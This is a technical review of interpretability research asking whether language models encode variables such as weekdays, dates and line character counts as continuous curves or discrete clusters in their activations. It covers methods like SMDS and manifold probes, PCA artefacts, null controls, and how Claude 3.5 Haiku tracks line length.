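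A model could still use the points between weekdays on the circle to represent uncertainty. If it was unsure whether a flight leaves on Monday or Tuesday, it could represent this as a point halfway between the two. Gupta and colleagues tested sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and varied how strongly the wording favoured one day. The activations moved mainly along the spoke from the centre of the circle through a day, rather than around the circle. The researchers also examined ordinary text, taking almost 50,000 web excerpts ending in the name of a weekday. They used a third of the excerpts to find the weekday plane, and the activations for the rest formed seven clusters. A different context shifted all seven together but did not rotate them towards their neighbours.

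Gupta and colleagues also looked at how later layers respond to points in the gaps. Previous work had found that small changes to a realistic activation usually have little effect on later layers, whereas the same changes to an unrealistic one have a large effect. The team fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven average activations at layer 2 and moved along it in equal steps. The model's output hardly changed near each weekday and changed quickly between weekdays, in a staircase pattern. They then measured sensitivity directly, using the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each entry of the layer-28 activation changes with each entry of the layer-2 activation. Its overall size had seven minima, one at each weekday.

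The output layer alone could impose the steps, because English has only seven weekday words. To reduce this risk, the researchers used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", after which another weekday is an unlikely next word. When they removed the weekday words from the output, the steps became smaller but did not disappear. A harder objection is that layer 2 is close to the input, so the activation there probably still depends mostly on which of seven words the model has just read, and some discreteness is to be expected. The response was smoother when they moved along a curve at layer 28 instead. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to late layers representing the coming output more than the day itself. That explanation is plausible, but the staircase still describes the early layers better than the late ones.

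On balance, the weekday circle looks like seven discrete states arranged in a ring. The ring does encode the order of the days, which a one-hot code would not. But weekdays are a poor test of whether networks can represent continuous variables, because the day of the week is hardly continuous in language. Writers rarely need to specify a time 30% of the way from Monday to Tuesday, and when they do, they give the day and the hour separately, much as Llama does.

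### Position in space, in discrete pieces

Position in three-dimensional space is clearly continuous. In *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied Dora-VAE, a network that compresses 3D objects and then reconstructs them. It samples 4,096 points from each object and stores a vector of 64 numbers for each point. Three features, one for each coordinate, could give a point's position. Miao and colleagues trained an SAE with 512 features on vectors from 53,000 objects. Most of the features marked position, typically by being active in one or more stripes along an axis and inactive elsewhere, rather than by growing stronger as a point moved further along the axis.

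They then removed features gradually, in steps of 5%, and measured the error in the reconstructed object. Across 848,000 such experiments, the error typically followed an S-shaped curve, hardly changing at first, then rising quickly around a transition point and levelling off. The features with the largest effect had the sharpest transitions. In their illustrated examples, part of a shape faded from its old position and appeared in a new one without passing through the space between. They conclude that the features approximate a discrete state space, in which each feature is essentially on or off.

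Miao and colleagues suspect that a feature that begins by growing steadily along an axis gradually specialises in the far end during training. The gradient that adjusts a feature's direction is proportional to the feature's strength, so inputs on which the feature is strong shape it most. They did not follow a network through training to check this explanation.

The stripes are weak evidence that the network's representation is discrete, because an SAE would also produce them from a continuous curve. Engels and colleagues trained an SAE with ten directions on points spread uniformly around a circle. The directions spread out around the circle, and only some of them were active for any one point, even though the data were continuous.

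One of Miao and colleagues' own checks also suggests that the divisions come from the SAE. They trained ten SAEs of each size on different parts of the data and compared the directions they found. If the network had a fixed set of states, the SAEs should have found similar directions, but the average cosine similarity between matched directions was 0.42 with 256 features, 0.30 with 512 and 0.21 with 1,024. Miao and colleagues suspect that position can be divided up in many ways, and that larger dictionaries allow more of them.

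The removal experiments are better evidence because they involve the network's own decoder, but they are also inconclusive. If position lay on a curve, with one SAE feature for each stretch of it, removing a feature would push the activation off the curve rather than along it, so we wouldn't expect the shape to slide. The S-shaped error doesn't settle the matter either, because the error for a sliding shape can also level off once the shape no longer overlaps its old position. Miao and colleagues did replace one position feature with another, which moved part of an object to the new region intact, but they swapped the whole amount at once. A gradual move between neighbouring regions would have been more informative.

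### What would count as a curve

The most direct evidence for a curve is individual activations, not averages, in the gaps between concepts. If half of a set of ambiguous sentences land on Monday and half on Tuesday, their mean lies midway between the two, where there are no activations. Gupta and colleagues examined the groups separately for this reason. The manifold defined earlier is made of means, so a plot of it can be smooth even if the activations form a row of separate clusters. The inputs also need a control, such as the rainy days Gupta and colleagues used, to show that the position in the gap depends on the variable.

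A second test is to fit a curve to the activations for some values and check whether it predicts the activations for others. If a network stores distance as a curve, a fit to 10, 20 and 30 centimetres should predict where 15 and 25 will fall. If it stores the distances as unrelated categories, the activations for 10 and 20 would not predict the one for 15. The test is stronger when the values are more finely spaced. A circle fitted to six days of the week would pass close to the seventh, but this would only confirm that the days are evenly arranged. Sarfati and colleagues had a better case in the nine means they gave Llama, although they interpolated between probe vectors rather than activations.

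Interpolation tests how the rest of the network responds to intermediate points. If the curve represents a continuous variable, moving an activation halfway along it from 10 to 20 centimetres should make the model behave as it does at 15, not produce a blend of its behaviour at 10 and 20. If the model had a row of discrete clusters instead, its output would stay near one value and then jump to the next. The test is fair only if the output can express intermediate values, which is possible for hours and distances but not for weekday names.

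Some variables take only whole-number values, such as the number of characters in a line of text, so even an ideal representation of them is a set of separate values. The useful comparison is then between the distance separating neighbouring values and the spread within each one. If the activations for 42 and 43 characters overlap, and a curve fitted to the even counts runs through the odd ones, then a curve is an accurate description of the representation. By contrast, adjacent weekdays in Llama are between 44° and 60° apart, and no activations from ordinary text fall between them.

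## Finding the curve when the variable is known

Before anyone can check whether a curve fitted to the even character counts runs through the odd ones, they need the curve. When the variable is known, the basic procedure is short:

1. Write inputs that differ in the variable, such as lines of text that break off after 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 characters, each in many contexts.
2. Run the network on every input and record the activation at one layer, at the last token.
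3. Average the activations that share a value. Each average is a centroid.
4. Run PCA on the 100 centroids.
5. Plot the centroids on the first few components, join them in order, and look at the shape.
6. Take inputs from contexts that played no part so far and project their activations onto the same components.

(The robot study does the same with joint angles and distances.)

Each of these steps can mislead. It is hard to vary only one quantity, because a line with more characters usually has more tokens too. A network that counted tokens and ignored characters would still produce an orderly row of centroids. Comparing lines with the same number of tokens but different numbers of characters would distinguish the two kinds of counting. The choice of layer and token also matters. The network may hold the variable somewhere else, so a plot with no clear shape is only weak evidence that the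 network doesn't represent it.

Averaging is the riskiest step, but with 100 unrelated contexts per value, it shrinks the variation due to context to about a tenth of its size. Averaging is safe if, as Modell assumes, the variable and the context are independent and contribute separate terms to the activation. Each centroid then equals the point on the true curve plus a constant vector. If the terms are not separate, averaging can erase a curve, as with the English and French circles.

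If the variable and the context are not independent, averaging can even create a curve out of nothing. Suppose a network does not represent line length at all, and its activation is always $A$ for verse, $B$ for prose and $C$ for program code. Short lines are mostly verse and long lines mostly code, so at a fraction $t$ of the maximum length the three shares are $(1-t)^2$, $2t(1-t)$ and $t^2$. The centroid is then

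$$(1-t)^2 A + 2t(1-t)\,B + t^2 C$$

This is a smooth parabolic arc from $A$ to $C$ that bends towards $B$, even though every activation sits at one of three points. Plotting the individual activations would reveal the problem, and using the same mix of contexts at every length would prevent it.

Running PCA on centroids instead of raw activations helps keep unrelated variation out of the first components. If a change of topic moves the activation by 10 units and a change in the count moves it by 1, the first components of the raw activations will reflect topic. PCA still ranks directions by variance among the centroids, so a part of the curve that varies little can drop out of the plot. Someone also has to look at the plot and decide whether it shows a ring, an arch or a few clumps.

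### Testing a shape by its distances

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, replace that last judgement with a score. Their method, SMDS, starts from a hypothesis about the shape, written as a table of distances between values. For dates, they scale the year so that 1 January is 0 and 31 December is 1. If two dates are $\delta$ apart on this scale, the hypotheses give these distances:

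| Hypothesis | Distance | $\delta$ = 0.25 | $\delta$ = 0.5 | $\delta$ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | $\delta$ | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Semicircle | $2\sin(\pi\delta/2)$ | 0.77 | 1.41 | 1.85 |
| Circle | $2\sin(\pi\min(\delta, 1-\delta))$ | 1.41 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| Clusters | 1 for any two different values | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Classical multidimensional scaling turns a table of distances between values into coordinates. It squares the distances, subtracts each row's mean and then each column's mean, and multiplies by −½, which converts the squared distances into dot products. The leading eigenvectors of the result, scaled by the square roots of their eigenvalues, give the coordinates of points that lie the required distances apart. A regression then finds the linear map $W$ that best sends each activation to the coordinates for its value. $W$ is in effect a linear probe whose target is a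 position on a shape.

The score comes from activations that the regression has not seen. With $d_{ij}$ for the hypothesised distance between examples $i$ and $j$, the stress is

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\big(\|Wx_i - Wx_j\| - d_{ij}\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2}$$

$S$ is 0 for a perfect fit and 1 for a map that sends every activation to the same point. Tiblias and colleagues report −log $S$, so a higher score is better.

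Their prompts describe three people who each do something at a stated time, followed by an unfinished sentence such as "The first person that took a bus was". The value is the time that belongs to the right answer. They ran the method on small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models and on larger Llamas. These are some of the scores for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct:

| Variable | Line | Line, log scale | Semicircle | Circle | Clusters |
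|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date in the year | 1.85 | 1.23 | 2.15 | **2.27** | 0.46 |
| Length of an activity | 1.87 | **2.94** | 2.10 | 1.87 | 1.16 |
| Year of a historical event | 1.81 | 1.74 | **1.99** | 1.71 | 0.58 |
| Time of day | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.96 | **1.21** | 0.89 |

The winning shapes make sense. Dates wrap around, and the events, which run from 1900 to 2000, follow an open arc. Durations fall on a logarithmic line, where the step from days to weeks is about as long as the step from months to years. But Tiblias and colleagues point out that the durations in their prompts were spaced logarithmically, so the dataset may explain this result.

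Many of the margins are small. To separate a circle from a semicircle, the researchers resampled the data 500 times and tested whether the ranking held. It did for almost every variable. But a shape can reliably rank first without fitting well. For the time of day, the circle ranked first at the end of the prompt even though the method could not recover an organised shape there. There was a clear ring at the token where the time was written.

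The scores are also hard to compare across shapes. With shuffled labels, which leave no structure to find, the circle scored between 0.81 and 1.00 on dates, while the logarithmic line scored between 0.45 and 0.52 on durations. Two-thirds of the pairs of points on a ring are between one and two radii apart, so even a shapeless cloud fits a ring moderately well. For time of day, the circle scored 1.21 in Llama, compared with 0.99 for shuffled labels, and in Qwen the difference was only 0.07. The shuffled scores cover only the best-scoring shape for each variable, so we can't tell whether the line beat its own baseline by more than the circle did.

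The low score for clusters also doesn't settle whether dates form separate clumps. The cluster hypothesis requires every pair of values to be equally far apart, but the researchers projected onto three dimensions, where only four points can meet that requirement, and 365 days would need 364 dimensions.

Tiblias and colleagues also report that the shape changes with the question. They used the same kind of sentences about dates and varied the ending. When the prompt ended with "The first person that took a bus was", the activations for the dates at the end of the prompt formed a ring. When it asked for the only person who did something in a given season, they formed four clusters, and when it asked about a cold or a warm month, they formed two. The researchers interpret this as the model reshaping the manifold to suit the task.

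The four clusters in the season prompts may only reflect which season word the model had just read. The value is the season of the right answer, and the question names that season a word or two before the activation being studied ("in fall is"). Ruling this out would require a question that doesn't name the season, such as who was born in the same season as Anna. The two clusters for warm and cold months are even less informative, because a line, a semicircle and a pair of clusters fit any two points equally well. All three scored exactly 6.31 in Llama. The circle scored 0 because the two labels were 0 and 1, which its formula treats as the same point.

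### Learning the shape from the data

SMDS can only compare shapes that someone has thought of. Modell's Manifold Probe, which found the decade-like functions of release dates described earlier, needs no such list. Besides the usual weights $w$ and constant $b$, it searches for the function $f$ of the variable $z$ that a linear probe can best predict, by minimising

$$\sum_i \big(f(z_i) - w\cdot x_i - b\big)^2 + \lambda_w\|w\|^2 + \lambda_f \int f''(z)^2\,dz$$

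The last term penalises functions that bend sharply. We require $f$ to have mean 0 and variance 1, because otherwise the best choice would be $f = 0$, which is perfectly predictable but useless. The probe finds the most predictable function first, then the most predictable one uncorrelated with it, and so on. Modell builds the functions from short cubic pieces, which turns the search into an eigenvalue problem with an exact solution.

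A second stage converts the functions back into a curve. For each $f_k$, a regression finds the vector $u_k$ by which the activation moves, on average, when $f_k$ rises by 1. The estimated curve is

$$\hat\varphi(z) = u_1 f_1(z) + u_2 f_2(z) + \dots$$

The second stage is needed because the direction that best reads a variable is often not the direction in which the network writes it. Suppose an activation equals $z\,(1, 0) + s\,(1, 1)$, where $z$ is the variable, $s$ is the topic, and each is independently +1 or −1 at random. The first stage finds $w = (1, -1)$, which cancels the topic and returns $z$ exactly. The second stage averages the product of $z$ and the activation. The topic's contribution averages to zero, leaving (1, 0), the direction in which the activation moves as $z$ changes. The same method works for curves, so the probe can separate manifolds that overlap, as the two directions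 do here. But it depends on independence as much as centroids do. If $z$ and $s$ are correlated so that their product averages 0.5, the second stage returns (1.5, 0.5), which includes part of the topic's direction.

Modell fitted the probe to half of the songs, films and books and tested it on the rest. The probe's predictions of the functions improved through the first half of Llama 2-7b's layers and then levelled off. At layer 16, the functions that roughly pick out decades had test R² values between 0.34 and 0.44, so a single title's activation gives only a rough idea of its decade. A similar fit to 17,381 places in the United States produced a surface instead of a curve, and many of the functions each peaked over a single state.

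The method needs many more examples than the activations have dimensions, which for the largest models could mean tens of thousands of examples. With fewer examples, Modell suggests first reducing the dimension of the activations with PCA.

### Estimating dimension and counting holes

Estimators of intrinsic dimension can test for a curve without labels for the values. They measure how fast the number of neighbours around a point grows with distance. Doubling the radius roughly doubles the number of neighbours on a curve and quadruples it on a surface. The estimate is wrong when noise is as large as the gaps between values, because at that scale the points spread out in every direction the noise does. The estimate is too high if a second quantity, such as the strength of a feature, also varies.

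Persistent homology, the hole-finding method used on the mouse recordings, cannot distinguish an arc from a straight line, because neither has a hole. It can also make a few clusters look like a ring. If the seven weekdays sit at the corners of a heptagon of radius 1, the balls that the method grows around them join into a ring when their radius reaches 0.43. The hole in that ring does not close until the radius reaches 1, so it counts as long-lived even though there are no points between the days.

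### Arches and sine waves that PCA produces by itself

In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) compared 401 members of the US House of Representatives by how often each pair disagreed in 669 roll calls from 2005. When they plotted the members with multidimensional scaling, the points formed two neat horseshoes, one for each party. Political opinion presumably isn't shaped like a horseshoe, and the paper explains where the shape came from.

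Suppose the members of one party stand at equal intervals along a line from 0 to 1. If all the distances between them were exact, the method would return the line. But the researchers trusted only the small distances, so they replaced each distance $d$ with $1 - e^{-d}$, which is close to $d$ for near neighbours and flattens out for distant pairs. The distance from either end to the middle is then 0.39, and the distance from end to end is 0.63. A straight line would need 0.79, so the line has to bend. For a member at position $t$, the first two coordinates turn out to be proportional to

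$$\sin\big(3.67\,(t - \tfrac12)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(6.39\,(t - \tfrac12)\big)$$

The first rises along almost the whole line, while the second rises and then falls. Plotted against each other, they make an arch.

Activations need no such adjustment to produce the same effect. In many representations, neighbouring values have similar activations and distant values are all about equally dissimilar, which is the same flattening. The waves then follow from a short calculation. The coordinates that PCA gives the points along one component form an eigenvector of the table of their dot products, meaning that multiplying the table by this list of coordinates only rescales the list. Suppose the dot product of values $i$ and $j$ depends only on the gap between them, $m = j - i$, and call it $k(m)$. For a wave $\cos(\omega j)$, the multiplication gives

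$$\sum_m k(m)\cos\big(\omega(i+m)\big) = \cos(\omega i)\,\sum_m k(m)\cos(\omega m)$$

because the sine terms for $m$ and $-m$ cancel. The wave comes back multiplied by a number, so it is an eigenvector. For similarities that fall off smoothly, that number is largest for the slowest waves, and PCA lists those first. The calculation is exact when the values wrap around. On an open range, the ends change the waves slightly, which is why the horseshoe's frequencies are such odd numbers. (Physicists meet the same waves in crystals and other regular grids. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, relates the variance of each component there to a Fourier transform of the data.)

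This calculation can produce waves from data that contain none. Konstantin (2012) took one vector of random steps, shifted it by random amounts to make 1,000 copies, and ran PCA on them. The components were sines and cosines. In neuroscience, Shinn (2023) showed that smooth signals shifted in time also give oscillating components, and called them phantom oscillations. In *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's paper, Dyer and Kording (2023) add that more flexible methods can also find structure that is not there. One method designed to find rotations in neural activity has found them in data that had none.

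The random walk is probably the most useful example for interpretability, because it is smooth even though each step is random. In a space with many dimensions, each step is nearly perpendicular to all the others, so the walk resembles the path (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1), with a new dimension at every step. It never comes back towards its start. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, showed that the $k$-th principal component of an $n$-step walk follows $\cos(\pi k t/n)$ at step $t$, and a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formula closely.

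The first two components trace a parabola because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$. The second and third trace a curve that crosses itself and encloses a loop. The variance of the $k$th component is proportional to $1/k^2$, so the first two account for 76% of the total. An arch that captures this much of the variance can therefore come from a path that uses as many dimensions as it has steps.

The blog post *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* describes an earlier case from human genetics. A 1994 book applied PCA to genetic data and found periodic patterns, which later work traced to the method. The post *the purposeful drunkard* raises the same problem for activations tracked across a transformer's layers. The residual stream can drift like a random walk as the layers add to it, and a plot of that drift will look orderly.

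If a researcher varies one quantity and holds the rest fixed, an arch shows that neighbouring values have similar activations, which would not be true of unrelated categories. It does not show that the representation needs only two dimensions or that it closes into a ring. The arch may also reflect a different variable from the one being studied. The character count rises along a line of text, but other quantities also change gradually from word to word, so activations recorded along one passage could form an arch in a model that never counts characters.

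### Controls

The simplest way to check a suspected ring is to measure distances in the full activation space. On a real ring of dates, 31 December is about as close to 1 January as 2 January is, whereas on a random walk the expected distance from the start keeps growing, whatever the plot looks like.

With a few hundred examples in a few thousand dimensions, a regression can map the training points almost anywhere, so Tiblias and colleagues shuffled the labels to see how well their method would fit meaningless ones. For dates in Llama, shuffling lowered the circle's score from 1.93 to 1.00. But shuffling is a poor control for arches because it also destroys smoothness, so any smooth data will score higher than its shuffled version. Parallel analysis, a method for choosing the number of components, has the same weakness when its baseline is shuffled data.

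A better comparison is with random data that are equally smooth. *Putative rhythms in attentional switching can be explained by aperiodic temporal structure* makes this case for experiments that look for rhythms in how accurately people respond over time. Methods that compare the results with time-shuffled copies detect rhythms in data that have none. The alternative generates artificial data in which each moment depends on the ones before it, as in the real data, but with no rhythm built in. In simulations, this avoided the false positives and still detected real rhythms, though it missed most of those below 4 cycles per second and most of those that changed accuracy by less than 20 percentage points. Slow waves are the hardest to distinguish from drift, which is a problem here because PCA puts slow waves in its first components.

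For activations, a researcher could generate random centroids whose neighbours are as similar to each other as in the real data, run the whole procedure on them, and count only the structure in the real data that goes beyond what the random centroids produce. Researchers have used this kind of matched null for curve detectors in a vision network. The random centroids should not match the real similarity at every separation between values of the variable, because they would then reproduce any real ring and the test could never detect one.

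Held-out contexts are a useful test only if the researcher projects them onto the principal components fitted to the original contexts. Two independent random walks both give an arch when each has its own PCA, so similar plots from two separately fitted sets of prompts are very weak evidence. If the researcher instead projects the second walk onto the first walk's components, the arch almost disappears, because the two walks point in unrelated directions. A curve that depends on the variable should still appear in this projection, but a curve that depends on the number of tokens would too if the new contexts have the same confound as the old ones.

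An intervention can show whether the model uses the directions. Tiblias and colleagues added noise to the last token of each date at the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Noise confined to the two dimensions their method had found made the model's answers worse, whereas noise in random subspaces had no detectable effect until the subspaces had about 100 dimensions. The plane is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of the fit. The result is weaker evidence about how the dates are arranged in the plane, because noise there would harm the answers just as much if the dates formed separate clusters instead of a curve.

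## How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in a line

To learn whether a model uses the order of the values on a curve, a researcher has to move an activation from one value to another and check whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Gurnee and colleagues did this for the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also worked out how the model computes and uses the count, so theirs is probably the most complete account of a curve in a large language model.

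Source code, emails and court rulings often have a maximum line width, and a model that predicts such text has to detect when a line is full. In the paper's main example, the maximum width is 50 characters, and the line so far, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The continuation " aluminum." is ten characters long, but only eight are left, so the right prediction is a newline, the character that ends a line. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which would fit.

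A person can see at a glance whether the next word will fit on the line, but Haiku receives a sequence of tokens without their lengths or the line width. It has to infer the width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current one, subtract that count from the width, and compare the result with the length of a word it has not yet written.

Gurnee and colleagues took varied prose, removed the newlines, and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5, breaking only between words. Haiku adapted to every width, and by the third line it predicted newlines in the right places with high probability.

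The researchers first tried to find the mechanism with probes and patching alone, and failed. They were fitting probes for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a blend of line width and current position. They then used a dictionary of 10 million features from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for several layers. With these features they drew an attribution graph, a map of which features excite or inhibit which others on a given prompt. They learned which variables to sweep from the graph, which contained features for the position in the line, the width of the previous line and the distance from the limit.

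### Four views of the count

Gurnee and colleagues describe the count as a set of features, a subspace, a curve and a bank of probes, and regard these as views of the same object.

The activity of ten crosscoder features rises and then falls smoothly as the character count increases. Their tuning curves get wider at higher counts, much as the brain represents large numbers more coarsely than small ones. At most counts, two features are active. Dictionaries of three sizes produced features with very similar ranges, although some features split according to line width. For example, of three features that respond between about 20 and 45 characters, one responds at every width, one mostly in wide lines, and one mostly when the line is nearly full.

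To find the subspace, the researchers averaged the layer 2 residual stream over all tokens with the same character count, which gave 150 centroids, and ran PCA on them. Six components captured 95% of the variance. In these six dimensions, the centroids form a curve that looks like a helix in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the next three. When the researchers rebuilt the activations from the ten features alone, the averages followed almost the same curve, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

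The bank of probes has 150 logistic probes, one for each count from 1 to 150. Each probe scores an activation, and together the scores give a probability for every count. Their typical (root mean squared) error was 5 characters. A probe's response falls with distance from its own count, then rises again slightly. This rise is called ringing, and it is a side effect of fitting the curve into so few dimensions.

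A single linear probe also predicts the count, with the R² of 0.985 mentioned earlier, but a curve can easily produce a value this high. On smooth data, as in the random walk, the first principal component tends to be half a cosine wave across the range. If all counts are equally common, a linear fit to this component alone predicts the count with an R² of 96/π⁴, or about 0.986, and adding further components can only improve the fit. The close match between the two numbers is a coincidence, since real activations are noisy, but the calculation shows that an R² this high is weak evidence that the counts lie along a straight line.

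The 95% share of variance is weak evidence that the count needs only six dimensions, because the first six components of a random walk in many dimensions hold 91% of its variance. The experiments that change the count are much better evidence.

### How attention heads add up the characters

Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, do most of the counting. A head computes a query vector from the current token's activation and a key vector from the activation of each token it can attend to. The dot product of query and key is a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The head then applies a fixed linear map to the activations and outputs the weighted average of the results. A transformer also has multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately, but Gurnee and colleagues found that attention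 affected the count four times as much, so they left the MLPs out of their analysis.

The model starts from the length of each token, which is already encoded in its embedding, the vector with which the token enters the residual stream. The average embeddings for token lengths from 1 to 14 characters form a rough circle, with a ripple in the third component.

In principle, a single attention head could count the characters in a line. Suppose it puts all its attention on the last newline by default, but gives each later token a fixed weight of 0.05. The newline contributes nothing to the output, and each later token contributes a vector in the same fixed direction, with length equal to the token's number of characters, so the output always lies on a straight ray. After tokens of 4, 6 and 5 characters, the output is 0.05 × (4 + 6 + 5) = 0.75 units long. This works for up to 20 tokens, when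 the newline's weight reaches zero.

Haiku divides the line between several attention heads. Each head attends to the newline for the first few tokens, then spreads its attention over a limited number of recent tokens, with the switch happening at a different place for each head. Head 1 in layer 0, the first layer, attends to the newline for about four tokens. During that time the line is probably at most about 15 characters long, and the head pushes the activation towards counts of 5 to 20 and away from 30 to 80. Once its attention has left the newline entirely, the line must contain about eight tokens, and the head defaults to a count of 40. It then corrects for token length, lowering the estimate towards 10 to 35 for tokens shorter than four characters and raising it for tokens of five characters or more. While its attention is split between the newline and later tokens, its output is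 a mixture of these two behaviours.

Haiku starts from something like a token count multiplied by the average token length, then corrects for token length. The correction is evidence that Haiku does more than count tokens, since counting tokens would not require it.

Each layer 0 head's output still lies almost along a ray, and the curve appears only in the sum of the outputs. Suppose one head's output grows from 0 to 1 along the direction (1, 0) over the first 20 characters and then stays there, while a second head's output grows from 0 to 1 along (0, 1) between 20 and 40 characters. Their sum is (0.5, 0) at 10 characters, (1, 0) at 20, (1, 0.5) at 30 and (1, 1) at 40. This path has two straight segments, one from each head, that meet at a corner at (1, 0). With more heads and more gradual transitions, the corners become a smooth bend.

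Five layer 0 heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93. Adding six heads from layer 1 raises this to 0.97. The layer 1 heads also use token lengths, but they receive the layer 0 estimate too and can refine it. Their inputs therefore already lie on a curve, as do their outputs.

This mechanism also makes it unlikely that the individual activations form separate clusters that are lost in the averages. Attention weights shift gradually from token to token and the length corrections are small, so it is hard to see how the heads would leave empty space between clusters. The error of 5 characters doesn't rule clusters out, because ten clusters, each covering 15 counts, would produce about the same error. A plot of individual activations around, for example, 42 characters would have settled the question more directly.

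### Comparing the count with the line width

Each newline token carries a separate count, the length of the line it ends. Haiku seems to compute this count in much the same way, with a partly different set of heads. How it combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one estimate of the width is unknown. It might use the length of the longest line so far, or an average weighted towards recent lines.

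The current token now holds the count and the newline holds the width, and the model needs the difference. Certain heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, find it by rotating one curve against the other. A plain circle shows the idea. Put the count at angle $a$ and the width at angle $b$, and let the head rotate the count by $d$. The score is the dot product of the two resulting points:

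$$\cos(a+d)\cos b + \sin(a+d)\sin b = \cos(a + d - b)$$

The score is highest when $b - a = d$, that is, when the distance left on the line equals the head's rotation. If each character takes up 2°, 150 characters cover 300° and the two ends stay apart. In the aluminum example, the count of 42 is then at 84° and the width of 50 at 100°. A head that rotates by 16°, or eight characters, moves the count to 100° and gets the maximum score of 1. The score depends only on the difference, so the same head also scores 1 at a count of 112 in a line of 120, and it can detect the approaching edge at any line width.

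The real curves behave this way. In the residual stream, the probe vector for a character count is most similar to the probe vector for the same line width, but their cosine similarity never exceeds about 0.25. The boundary head's query and key maps align the two curves with an offset, so that each count best matches a slightly larger width, with a similarity close to 1. A random head from the same layer produces almost no pattern.

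An attention head can only apply linear maps. On a circle, a rotation is a linear map that moves every count forward by the same amount, but most twisting curves have no such map. A linear map can still shift Haiku's curve closely enough, because the curve is nearly a combination of circles traversed at different speeds, and each circle can rotate by its own angle. Gurnee and colleagues checked this by describing the curve with sine and cosine waves, which captured at most 10 percentage points less variance than the same number of principal components.

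One head is still not enough. These are the scores on the plain circle for three heads, with rotations written in characters:

| Characters left | Head with $d$ = 5 | Head with $d$ = 11 | Head with $d$ = 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.914 |
| 11 | 0.978 | 1.000 | 0.978 |
| 17 | 0.914 | 0.978 | 1.000 |

The head with $d$ = 11 gives the same score for 5 and 17 characters left, because both are six away from its peak. Either of the other two heads gives them different scores. A cosine is also flat at its peak, so each head is least sensitive to a change of one character where its score is highest. The softmax magnifies the small differences in the table. If the head multiplies its scores by 50 before the softmax, a drop from 1.000 to 0.914 cuts the newline's weight relative to another token by a factor of about 75.

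Haiku has boundary heads in several layers, usually in sets of about three. In the set that Gurnee and colleagues studied most closely, one head doesn't distinguish 5 characters left from 17. Its output varies most when between 0 and 10 or between 15 and 20 characters remain. The second head's output varies most between 10 and 20, and the third's between 5 and 15. Each head's output is almost one-dimensional, but their sum is a curve in a plane, with the numbers of characters remaining evenly spaced along it. The researchers say that after finding the first boundary head they predicted there would have to be more, and then found them, which gives their explanation some support.

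### Deciding whether the next word fits

About a third of the way through the model, some features respond to how close the line is to its limit, regardless of the next word. Later, the model combines this distance with the length of the word it is about to predict. The most influential feature in the attribution graph for the aluminum example activates when the next word would overrun the line. It raises the probability of a newline and lowers that of "aluminum". Its two largest inputs are a feature for the coming word "aluminum" and one for the approaching limit. Other features make a newline less likely when the next word only just fits.

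To see the geometry behind this, the researchers averaged activations about 90% of the way through the model, for each number of characters left and each length of the next token, from 1 to 15. The averages for each quantity form a curve that is only slightly bent, and the two curves lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces.

If the curves were straight, $i$ characters left could be the vector ($i$, 0) and a next word of length $j$ the vector (0, $j$). The activation contains their sum, ($i$, $j$). The word doesn't fit when $j$ is greater than $i$, so the line $j = i$ separates words that fit from words that don't, and the model can decide by subtracting the first coordinate from the second. In the aluminum example the sum is (8, 10), and 10 − 8 is positive, so the line should break. If both quantities were added along the same direction, the sum would be 18 in this example, but it would also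 be 18 for an eight-character word with ten characters left, which fits, so the sum wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

On real text, a flat boundary fitted to these averages separated positions followed by a newline from other positions with an AUC of 0.91. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen position of the first kind scores higher than a randomly chosen position of the second, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some of the error comes from the model's uncertainty about the next word, and some probably comes from longer words, which take up several tokens. Gurnee and colleagues concede that this part of the mechanism must be more complicated than they describe.

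Haiku also seems to predict a newline based mainly on whether the most likely next word fits on the line. It could in principle move the probability of every word that is too long to the newline. But the researchers found that its predictions at the end of a line differed too much from those for the same text without newlines for it to be doing this.

### Changing the count

Gurnee and colleagues tested the count subspace in two ways. First, they ablated it at one early layer by setting the activation's components along the top principal components of the centroids to zero, and compared the effect with ablating a random subspace of the same size. Ablating the count subspace made the model's predictions much worse when the next token was a newline and had little effect otherwise, so the subspace matters for line breaks in particular. But like the noise added to the dates, an ablation cannot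 show how the counts are arranged.

The second test was to change the count. At the end of the aluminum example, the researchers subtracted the average activation for the true count, 42, and added the average for another count $c$:

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

They did this at three adjacent early layers for the last word, and set the count on the word before it to 6 less so that the two counts would be consistent. The line is 50 characters wide and " aluminum." needs ten, so if Haiku used the new count, it should write the word at counts up to 40 and break the line above that. The patch changed whether Haiku broke the line, even when the researchers confined it to the six-dimensional subspace. Both kinds of test gave similar results on the two-dimensional subspace for characters remaining.

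Patching tests the arrangement because each patch moves the activation to a particular place on the curve. It is also better evidence for the six-dimensional description than the 95% of variance those dimensions explain. Its main weakness is that it was done on only one prompt. The averages for each count also reflect other things that change with line length, such as the number of tokens, and some of that may lie within the six dimensions.

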